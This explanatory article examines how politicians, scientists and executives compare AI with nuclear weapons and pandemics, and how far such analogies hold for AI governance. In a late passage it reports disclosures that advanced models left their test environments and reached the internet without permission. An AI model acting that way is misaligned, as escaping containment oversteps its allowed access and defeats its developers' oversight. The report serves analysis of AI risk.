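# Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics, and their effect on policy debate

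## What it means to compare AI with a known catastrophe

Since about 2023, politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies have regularly compared artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons or pandemics. The best-known case is a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside both. Some people make the comparison to convey how much harm AI could do. Others use it to argue for international inspectors, or for a crash programme to build the most powerful systems before a rival does. A few politicians mention it only to reject it. *Catastrophe framing* means presenting AI as a danger similar in kind or scale to nuclear war, a pandemic or human extinction.

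Academics make the comparison too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history or policy.

### The history behind the comparison

The Manhattan Project, a secret American-led programme begun in 1942, built the first atomic bombs. On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, and the city estimates that about 140,000 people had died by the end of that year.

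After the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, it and the United States raced each other until together they held tens of thousands of warheads. The usual account is that deterrence kept them from using these weapons, because each side could prevent an attack by threatening a response that would make attacking not worthwhile.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to detect whether any is being diverted to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without the bomb promise not to acquire it and accept IAEA inspection, while five recognised nuclear powers promise to help with peaceful uses and to negotiate towards disarmament. *Non-proliferation* is policy meant to stop more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous technology.

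Speakers who compare AI to a pandemic usually have COVID-19 in mind, especially its first weeks. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later. Many governments still did little until March, when the virus was already spreading widely in their countries.

### How an analogy works

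*Analogy*, by the psychologist Gentner (2025), defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The familiar case is called the *source* and the unfamiliar one the *target*. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system. Water and electric charge are different, but pressure drives water through a pipe much as voltage drives charge through a wire, and a narrow pipe reduces the flow much as a resistor reduces the current.

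Someone who has matched up those relations can take a further fact about pipes and guess that something similar holds for wires. Gentner and Smith call such a guess a candidate inference, and it still has to be checked. For example, plumbing also suggests that a cut wire should leak electricity onto the floor, and we have to look at wires to learn that it doesn't.

Anyone comparing AI with nuclear weapons picks out some features of nuclear history, matches each to something in AI, and draws lessons from what went wrong and what helped. The lessons depend on which features are chosen. A speaker who matches enriched uranium to advanced computer chips concludes that the chips should be tracked, while one who matches the Soviet Union to China may conclude that the priority is to develop the technology first. Between them, the works Hatz reviewed cover four separate problems: the early control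 of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules like those for power stations.

Comparing AI with a catastrophe also means choosing that comparison over others. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 comparisons for AI, including electricity, a brain, a slave and a parrot, and describes what each one brings to policymakers' attention. It gives nuclear weapons as an example of a "critical strategic asset", a comparison that draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and global proliferation. The comparison with electricity draws attention to industry and inequality.

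How much a poor match matters depends on what the analogy is for. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions. Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy relies mostly on the first use. Nuclear history provides warnings and a ready vocabulary for rivalry under extreme risk, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

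This is a fair defence of scholars. It is a weaker defence of a minister who says that AI is like the bomb and therefore needs the same kind of agency, because that conclusion depends on the likeness. Such comparisons may also influence the decision itself. *Analogies at War*, Khong's study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, argues that leaders use historical analogies to reason as well as to justify decisions already made. The analogies available to them included Munich and Korea, which supported fighting, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, which supported staying out.

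### Frames and framing effects

An analogy is one way to frame an issue. In *Framing*, a founding text of framing research, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In his example, American reporters who used the cold war frame treated a foreign civil war as a problem, attributed it to communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and suggested American support for the other side.

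Entman put as much stress on what a frame leaves out as on what it includes. A frame draws attention away from whatever it omits, and people seldom notice that an option is missing if nobody has mentioned it to them. An audience that thinks of AI as a bomb, for example, has no obvious way to think about a hiring program that rejects qualified women.

A *framing effect* is a change in people's opinions caused by how someone presents an issue. In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another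 group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

Applying that result to AI requires some care. The two versions described identical outcomes, so the students who were swayed by the wording were being inconsistent. "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons" adds a claim, possibly a true one, to the facts the listener already has, and a listener who becomes more worried on hearing it may be responding sensibly. Entman takes an example from survey research that is closer to the AI case. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized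 public health. Both considerations were real, and the question determined which one people had in mind.

Framing can shift some people's opinions while leaving most unchanged. The Institute for Law & AI describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to public-health-style measures. But most people in the virus group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority than in the beast group.

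### Scale, mechanism, remedy, and the direct link

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean several things, and much of the argument over it comes from people answering a claim the other side did not make. Three of the possible meanings are comparisons, and another claim sounds like a comparison but is not one.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of scale | AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons or a pandemic | Reasoned estimates of how many people an AI failure or misuse could kill, and how likely that is |
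| Comparison of mechanism | AI danger arises or spreads in the way nuclear or pandemic danger does | Facts about how people build, copy, steal and lose control of AI systems, set beside the same facts for bombs or viruses |
| Comparison of remedy | Governments should govern AI by the kinds of rules or institutions they use for nuclear technology or disease | The record of those institutions, and signs that their methods would work on software and chips |
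| Direct link | AI itself adds to a nuclear or biological danger, for example by helping someone make a pathogen | Tests of whether people get further with dangerous work when they have an AI system to help them |

A person can accept any one of these comparisons and reject the others. Several of the writers Hatz reviews accept the comparison of scale but not of remedy. They think AI could be catastrophic but doubt that an agency modelled on the IAEA could contain it, because software is far harder to monitor than uranium. Other writers want AI companies to report accidents and near-misses, as nuclear plants and airlines do. This comparison of remedy would make sense even if the worst possible AI accident were no worse than a plane crash. Computer worms spread between machines somewhat as a disease spreads between people, but nobody concludes that a worm could kill as many people as influenza.

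A direct link between AI and a known catastrophe doesn't depend on any similarity between them. If a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, the danger would be an ordinary biological one, and it would be just as great if AI were nothing like a virus. Firms that sell synthetic DNA might be able to help prevent this.

Writers often make several of these claims within a page without distinguishing them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", which compares their scale and explicitly sets mechanism aside. In the same passage, it warns of a direct link, that AI models might assist in the synthesis of new pathogens, and recommends audits, incident reports and export controls. Each of these points may be right, but evidence that AI could help create pathogens would not show that export controls would work.

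One objection to the scheme is that people do not keep the claims separate in practice, even though they are logically distinct. The Institute for Law & AI points out that proposals for an international AI body modelled on the IAEA, or on the physics laboratory CERN, tend to imply a comparison between AI and whatever those bodies deal with. Calling for "an IAEA for AI" suggests that AI is something like fissile material. The objection seems right about how people think, and it is a reason to ask for evidence for each claim separately.

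### Buffett's genie

The American investor Warren Buffett repeatedly compared AI with nuclear weapons in the years before his death at 96, which The Straits Times' *Berkshire Hathaway says Warren Buffett has died at 96* (2026) reported on 1 December. Mollman's *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb* (2023) reports that at his company's annual meeting in May 2023 he said of AI that "we won't be able to un-invent it", then immediately brought up the atom bomb. A year later, Quartz quoted him as saying that the AI genie was "part way out of the bottle", and by January 2026, in a CNBC programme, he said it was out. IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI* reports him saying that even the cleverest people in the field admitted they did not know where AI was going and that, unlike Columbus, they could not turn round and go home. He also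 said that the bomb had spread from one country to "eight, going on nine".

Buffett's comparison of AI with the bomb is about mechanism. He saw the same pattern in both, in which nobody can take the invention back, the experts are unsure what follows, and more and more owners get hold of it. He gave no estimate of the deaths AI might cause and proposed no treaty or agency for it.

AI's irreversibility proves less than it seems to, because nearly every invention, including penicillin, is irreversible. The remark is alarming mostly because it uses the bomb as its example, and very little because of the irreversibility the two technologies share. The experts' uncertainty is only loosely comparable. By 1945 the physicists had a fair idea of what their device would do and were much less sure what governments would do with it, whereas Buffett's AI experts are unsure about the technology itself.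 The comparison may even understate how easily AI can spread to new owners. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* observes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads cheaply once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public.

The image of a genie let out of a bottle also leaves out weapons inspections and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Some eighty years after Hiroshima, only about nine states have the bomb, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Scarce uranium, alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all contributed to that slow spread. The image also ignores the difference between a weapon and a technology with many peaceful uses, although Buffett himself acknowledged in 2024 that AI "may do wonderful things".

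When Buffett said in 2024 that the genie's power "scares the hell out of me", he was talking about nuclear weapons. The headline of Axios' *Warren Buffett* (2024) made AI the genie that scared him. This turned a remark about how a technology gets loose into something much closer to a claim about how terrible the technology is.

### Emergencies and securitisation

The theory of *securitisation*, from international relations, helps explain why such a comparison can matter so much. Securitisation is the process by which an issue moves out of ordinary politics and becomes a matter of security. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s and developed the idea with Barry Buzan and others who became known as the Copenhagen School. Someone with authority declares that the issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts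 this. Leaders can then justify measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, from secrecy to a state of emergency.

Securitisation theory does not cover whether a threat is real. Its supporters often note that terrorism heads security agendas although road accidents kill many more people. This shows that how widely people accept something as a threat can differ from how dangerous it is, though not that terrorism is harmless. Many of the theory's supporters still distrust securitisation because it cuts debate short, while some climate change campaigners want more of it because it brings attention and money.

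The emergency measure a speaker proposes is likely to depend on what they say is in danger. If AI threatens humanity, the obvious measure is an agreement with rivals. If it threatens the nation, because a rival might get it first, the measure is more likely to be a national programme that shuts the rival out. The history of the bomb offers a familiar precedent for each. The Manhattan Project was an emergency national programme. In a history that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments also seriously discussed handing the technology over to an international body, a proposal that would have looked naive in calmer times.

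## How scientists and science bodies made the comparison

Whether people accept that something threatens their survival depends partly on who says so, and the first well-known people to compare AI with nuclear weapons were businessmen. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk was comparing the scale of the dangers, and he gave no reasons beyond the book.

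Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a milder comparison at Stanford University in March 2019. He called AI "both promising and dangerous" and said few earlier technologies had been both, citing nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as an example.

Neither man was an AI researcher. But nine years after Musk's tweet, many of the world's leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that mentioned AI and nuclear war together, and the comparison began to look like a scientific finding.

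### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

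Over 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Gates and the musician Grimes. Some had experience with the risks AI was being compared to, such as Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' senior disarmament official.

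The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was short so that more people could agree with it. Two months earlier, Musk and many others had signed a longer letter asking for a pause in AI development, and a longer letter gives potential signatories more to object to. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a single sentence instead. The statement's preamble adds that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A researcher who had worried in private could now see that Hinton and Altman were worried too, and that colleagues could see this as well.

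Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, soon shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy, and other critics suspected AI companies of seeking regulation that would suit them.

### What the signatories agreed to

The sentence ranks priorities. It presupposes that AI could cause human extinction but gives no probability, so a researcher who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it.

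The statement places extinction from AI alongside "societal-scale" risks, most of which would leave the great majority of people alive, so it doesn't quite compare scale either. COVID-19, for example, killed millions but came nowhere near ending the species. Someone might sign because they think a small chance of extinction deserves as much effort as a large chance of another pandemic. Fortune described the signatories as warning of threats "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics", and many readers will have taken that to mean equal danger.

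The sentence also doesn't specify how AI would create the risk. A signatory might have been thinking of a system that escapes human control, terrorists helped by a capable AI assistant, or something else. It proposes no remedy either, so the heads of AI companies could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop building AI, and then continue building it.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further when he spoke for himself. He told ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". In the press release, he argued that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19, so it was not too early to build institutions for AI. He also argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so it should make the same effort with AI. This nuclear comparison concerns the remedy, and a signatory could reject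 it without contradicting the sentence they had signed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, organised a more specific, 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers aimed the new statement at companies including Google and OpenAI, whose AI chiefs had signed the 2023 one.

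### How the Doomsday Clock works

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has particular authority on nuclear weapons because Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project founded it in 1945. Its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents catastrophe, first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she explained in the *Bulletin*'s *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the time "suited my eye".

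Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock himself after talking to colleagues, beginning with the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. When he died in 1973, the *Bulletin*'s board of directors took over. A vote in 2008 split that board in two, according to the Bulletin's page *Science and Security Board*. One half, the Science and Security Board, now sets the time. It consults a Board of Sponsors that included eight Nobel laureates in 2026.

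CNN (2018) reported that the Science and Security Board met each June and November. Members discuss whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than it was a year earlier, and then make the same comparison with the Clock's whole history. They don't use a formula. Rachel Bronson, then the *Bulletin*'s president, told The Walrus (*The Doomsday Clock*) that nobody feeds data into a computer to set the Clock.

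The Doomsday Clock records a committee's judgement in a form that looks like a measurement. The board gave many reasons for moving it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, including the war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, and climate policy, so nobody can work out how many of the four seconds were due to AI.

### AI and the Clock

For sixty years the Doomsday Clock was about nuclear war. In 2007 the board decided to consider climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies as well, which allowed it to include AI. Fitzsimmons reported in *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future* that by January 2016 AI was among the board's reasons for the Clock's setting, mainly because of robotic weapons.

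A year later Bronson wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* that future innovation in biology, AI and computing "may pose similar global challenges" to those of nuclear power and climate change. The board thought that threats from autonomous machines could become existential in the coming decades if nobody governed them well, and it singled out weapons that choose whom to kill. Both remarks were cautious and about the future, but the Future of Life Institute listed AI among existential threats that "continue to grow" in its account of the same announcement.

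In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), the board called the idea that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative". It was cautious about the idea because AI can physically hurt people only through a device that acts on the world or through human decisions. That is true but only mildly reassuring, since software already runs power grids and people already act on what chatbots tell them. The board also expected the dangers, "existential or otherwise", to increase with each generation of models.

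The board worried more about how people were using AI. Militaries were using it to select targets in Ukraine and reportedly in Gaza. Russia planned to build it into the systems that command its nuclear forces. The head of US Strategic Command thought that software advising on nuclear use could come to include AI, but that a human would always decide. Terrorists or states might use it to design biological weapons. AI was also making false information easier to spread, which the board thought weakened the response to every other threat.

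Nearly all of these link AI directly to nuclear war or a pandemic. Disinformation does so less directly, by making it harder for a society to deal with either.

The board's language about AI grew stronger in 2026, though its examples hardly changed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) ended a list of risks with "the potential threat of artificial intelligence, and other apocalyptic dangers", and dropped the phrase "highly speculative". Its detailed examples were again military use, disinformation and the design of pathogens against which humans have no effective defence. The Bulletin's supporting essay, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), warns that officers might rely too heavily on systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect, even if a human always makes the final decision to launch. It does not argue that AI itself could wipe out humanity.

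The board will make that kind of claim when it thinks it has grounds, and in the same 2026 statement it called "mirror life" a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth. Mirror life would consist of bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. These mirror bacteria might escape the usual limits on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The board explained step by step how this could kill most living things, but offered no comparable explanation for AI.

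Publicity for the Clock blurs these distinctions. In the 2025 statement, the board called its setting the closest ever to "catastrophe". The *Bulletin*'s own press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), changed this to "closest ever to human extinction" in its headline and listed AI as one of the factors. Yet Herb Lin, the board member who covered AI in that release, talked about weapons and the spread of confusion.

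### The Royal Society fellows' letter

On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent an open letter to its president, Paul Nurse. They published it online the same day with an announcement headed *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Almost 200 researchers later signed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. The letter expressed the signatories' view, not the Society's, and asked the Society to adopt that view and press it on the government and the media.

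The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, written "as mathematicians", states in its first paragraph that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. This sets them apart from many of the best-known signatories of 2023 and makes the letter hard to dismiss as marketing.

Their argument starts from mathematics, which they know very well. An OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. They wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject and might soon surpass them. They thought it "highly likely" that the same systems were comparably strong in cybersecurity, controlling autonomous weapons, developing biological and chemical agents, and spreading misinformation. They called this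 an emergency and warned that by the time it was obvious to the public, it might be too late to act.

The first step of this argument rests on very strong expert testimony. The second is weaker, because mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward only the correct answers. Hacking is similar, since an attempt to break into a computer clearly succeeds or fails. Growing a dangerous virus is much less similar, because it needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and the results come slowly. The letter is therefore better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

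On extinction, the signatories relied on warnings from former employees of the large AI companies. They argued that the signatories' own experience in mathematics meant nobody should dismiss these warnings as "hype". The best-known warning came from Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at 10 per cent. The signatories did not calculate a probability of their own, and mathematical skill alone would not have been enough to do so.

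Mathematicians had sounded much more sceptical a few months earlier. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that in June 2026 more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which urged governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The declaration pointed out that companies competing for investors have a strong commercial reason to exaggerate. They still had that reason in September, but by then the Navier–Stokes result had given the September signatories the stronger case on mathematical ability. The Leiden professors' other concerns, including who gets credit for a proof and the use of AI in war and surveillance, do not depend on how capable the systems are.

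### Gates in 2026

Gates had signed the 2023 statement, which called for making AI risk "a global priority". In August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, and by then he was calling it "the world's top priority", as Weise, in *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*, reported. His most quoted remark came the following month, in a series of interviews:

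- On 15 September he used nuclear weapons as a contrast. He told NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that the American government has plenty of people who understand nuclear weapons, whereas private companies developed AI and the government is "playing catch-up".
- On 25 September Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, previewed an NBC television interview that went out two days later. Asked whether AI could end humanity, Gates answered that it could drive events that kill a billion people, but that it was hard to "get to 100%", in the words that The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* quotes.
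- On 29 September he went further in The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), a *New York Times* podcast. This was the first appearance of the remark that AI makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing". The same day Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, put it in a headline in the Danish newspaper B.T.

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. That is five times the number Gates gave for AI, so "look like nothing" is wrong if read as a comparison of scale, which is how it sounds.

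The headline conveyed almost none of his reasoning, which concerned access more than scale. According to a summary reposted in *When Gates says it you've got to be suspicious* (seemorerocks, 2026), he argued that only states can build a bomb, while anybody can copy an AI model or use it remotely. He also thought that satellites could count missile silos but could not see an AI program. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same interview he said AI had crossed the danger thresholds for biological and cyber attacks in early 2026. The danger he had in mind was someone with bad intentions working directly with a capable assistant.

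In Fortune, *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quoted another remark by Gates, that AI is "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". Two weeks later, Gates told Vatican News that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and more beneficial than nuclear energy. He had made the same comparison at Stanford in 2019, but with weaker claims about both the danger and the benefits. *比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026) summarised the Vatican News interview for Chinese readers.

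### What the experts are expert in

People who build AI are the best sources on what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and how well their makers can control them, all of which are important to the case for alarm. But a forecast of extinction also depends on whether a pathogen would spread, how armies would use a new weapon and whether governments would react in time. People learn little about these questions by training neural networks, and comparing AI with nuclear war also requires knowledge of nuclear war.

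The *Bulletin*'s board has the opposite strengths. Its 2025 members included physicists, arms-control scholars, a climate scientist and public-health specialists, and Lin works on cyber policy. They are well placed to judge what AI might do inside a nuclear command system, but less so to judge whether a future model could escape its developers.

Gates told Weise that coding is the subject he knows best, and that he was shocked when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became in some sense better at it than he was. His experience makes him well placed to judge AI's coding ability. He has also funded work on disease for decades, but his estimate of a billion deaths is a personal judgement.

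Executives' financial interests don't tell us whether they are exaggerating the danger of AI or playing it down, because both are plausible. In 2023 sceptics suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful. Gates now accuses the industry of playing it down to avoid frightening off the next investors, though he conceded that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger.

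A list of signatures also leaves out people who disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign in 2023 and has dismissed the fear of extinction as ridiculous. Finding out how common each view is requires asking researchers who did not volunteer their opinions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. About 70 per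 cent wanted research on AI safety to have more priority, so the researchers agreed more about priorities, the subject of the 2023 statement, than about the size of the risk.

Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted for the survey took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also predates the systems that alarmed Gates and the mathematicians, so opinion may have shifted a lot. Even so, it rules out the popular claims that nearly all AI researchers expect catastrophe and that only a fringe takes the possibility seriously.

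AI experts and skilled forecasters also disagreed about the risk from AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months debating the same questions. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Debate barely narrowed the gap. But both the specialists and the superforecasters thought nuclear war less likely than AI to cause extinction, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.074 per cent for nuclear war. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and a nuclear war could kill billions without coming close to that.

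## What carries over from nuclear weapons to AI, and what does not

Forecasts of extinction compare AI with nuclear war by the size of the danger. Most disputes about the nuclear comparison concern other features: what goes into the technology, who makes it, whether an outsider can detect it, and how it gets out of control. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security met in Washington to discuss the similarities and differences. The organisers' account, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes the analogy as "informative and incomplete", which is fair but doesn't specify which features carry over.

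### The size of the harm, and agreement about it

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear bomb does to a city. No AI system has killed people on that scale, so the claim that AI could do as much harm is a forecast. The specialists in Washington also regarded the effects of nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and the risks from AI as uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military life.

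Afina and Lewis (2023) gave this difference great weight in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They called the nuclear danger known and quantifiable, and found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. But they overstated how much is known about nuclear war when they wrote that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. The famine study by Xia and colleagues estimated that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would starve about 255 million people, an unprecedented catastrophe that would still leave most of humanity alive. Nobody has tested whether nuclear war could cause human extinction, either. Climate modellers can at least start from things they measure, such as the smoke from a burning city, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing as solid to start from.

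Evidence about AI has also grown since June 2023. In September 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published "The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy", an essay by the nuclear-policy specialists Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the essay points to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and accessed the internet without permission. The incidents did no large-scale damage, and they provide evidence about whether developers can contain an AI system but hardly any about how many people such a system could kill.

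*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter, the cold and famine that might follow when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. On this view, AI does its damage through long, uncertain chains of effects across the world's systems, and treating it as a sudden explosion encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The history of nuclear winter supports this fairly well, because scientists only worked out the possibility in the early 1980s, almost forty years after Hiroshima. The essay's own examples, which include disinformation and political polarisation, are weaker. They are slow and diffuse, so we can learn little from them about an AI system that shuts down a power grid in an afternoon. The comparison with nuclear winter also does not imply a smaller danger, since nuclear winter could kill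 far more people than the explosions.

Governments also agree less about AI than they did about the bomb in 1945, though the contrast with the decades that followed is smaller. After August 1945 no government doubted that the bomb worked. LaRoche and Panda think AI has had no comparable moment to turn fear into political action, and that the world cannot afford to wait for one. But agreement about the nuclear danger did not bring quick agreement about a remedy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) estimates that a workable framework against the spread of nuclear weapons took about 25 years. China and France, two of the five recognised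 nuclear powers, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

### Civilian and military uses

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and harmful applications, but an outsider can more easily separate the two in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that hard lines divide peaceful from military nuclear work, because a power station can run without using bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

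Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap more than these comparisons with AI suggest. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and enriching it to reactor grade takes more than half the work of reaching bomb grade. This is why governments have argued about Iran's centrifuges for over twenty years. But inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is and so tell reactor fuel from bomb material. Nobody has found a measurement that separates a drug-discovery model from a poison-design model, since the same model can do both.

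AI is also a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) emphasizes this difference, noting that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country can do without reactors, but giving up AI would deprive its hospitals, factories and offices of a useful tool, so governments will want stronger reasons for any rule that restricts it. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, but the comparison fails when regulators have to separate the two.

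### Uranium, chips and weights

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Engineers concentrate it by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning the gas in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle, now a little richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Thousands of centrifuges repeat this until the uranium-235 share reaches 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations, or about 90 per cent for weapons.

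The IAEA can keep accounts of this material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb: 25 kilograms of uranium-235, if the uranium is highly enriched. For each plant and each accounting period, inspectors check a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

The answer should be close to zero, allowing for measurement error. If 25 kilograms really are missing, they are no longer at the plant.

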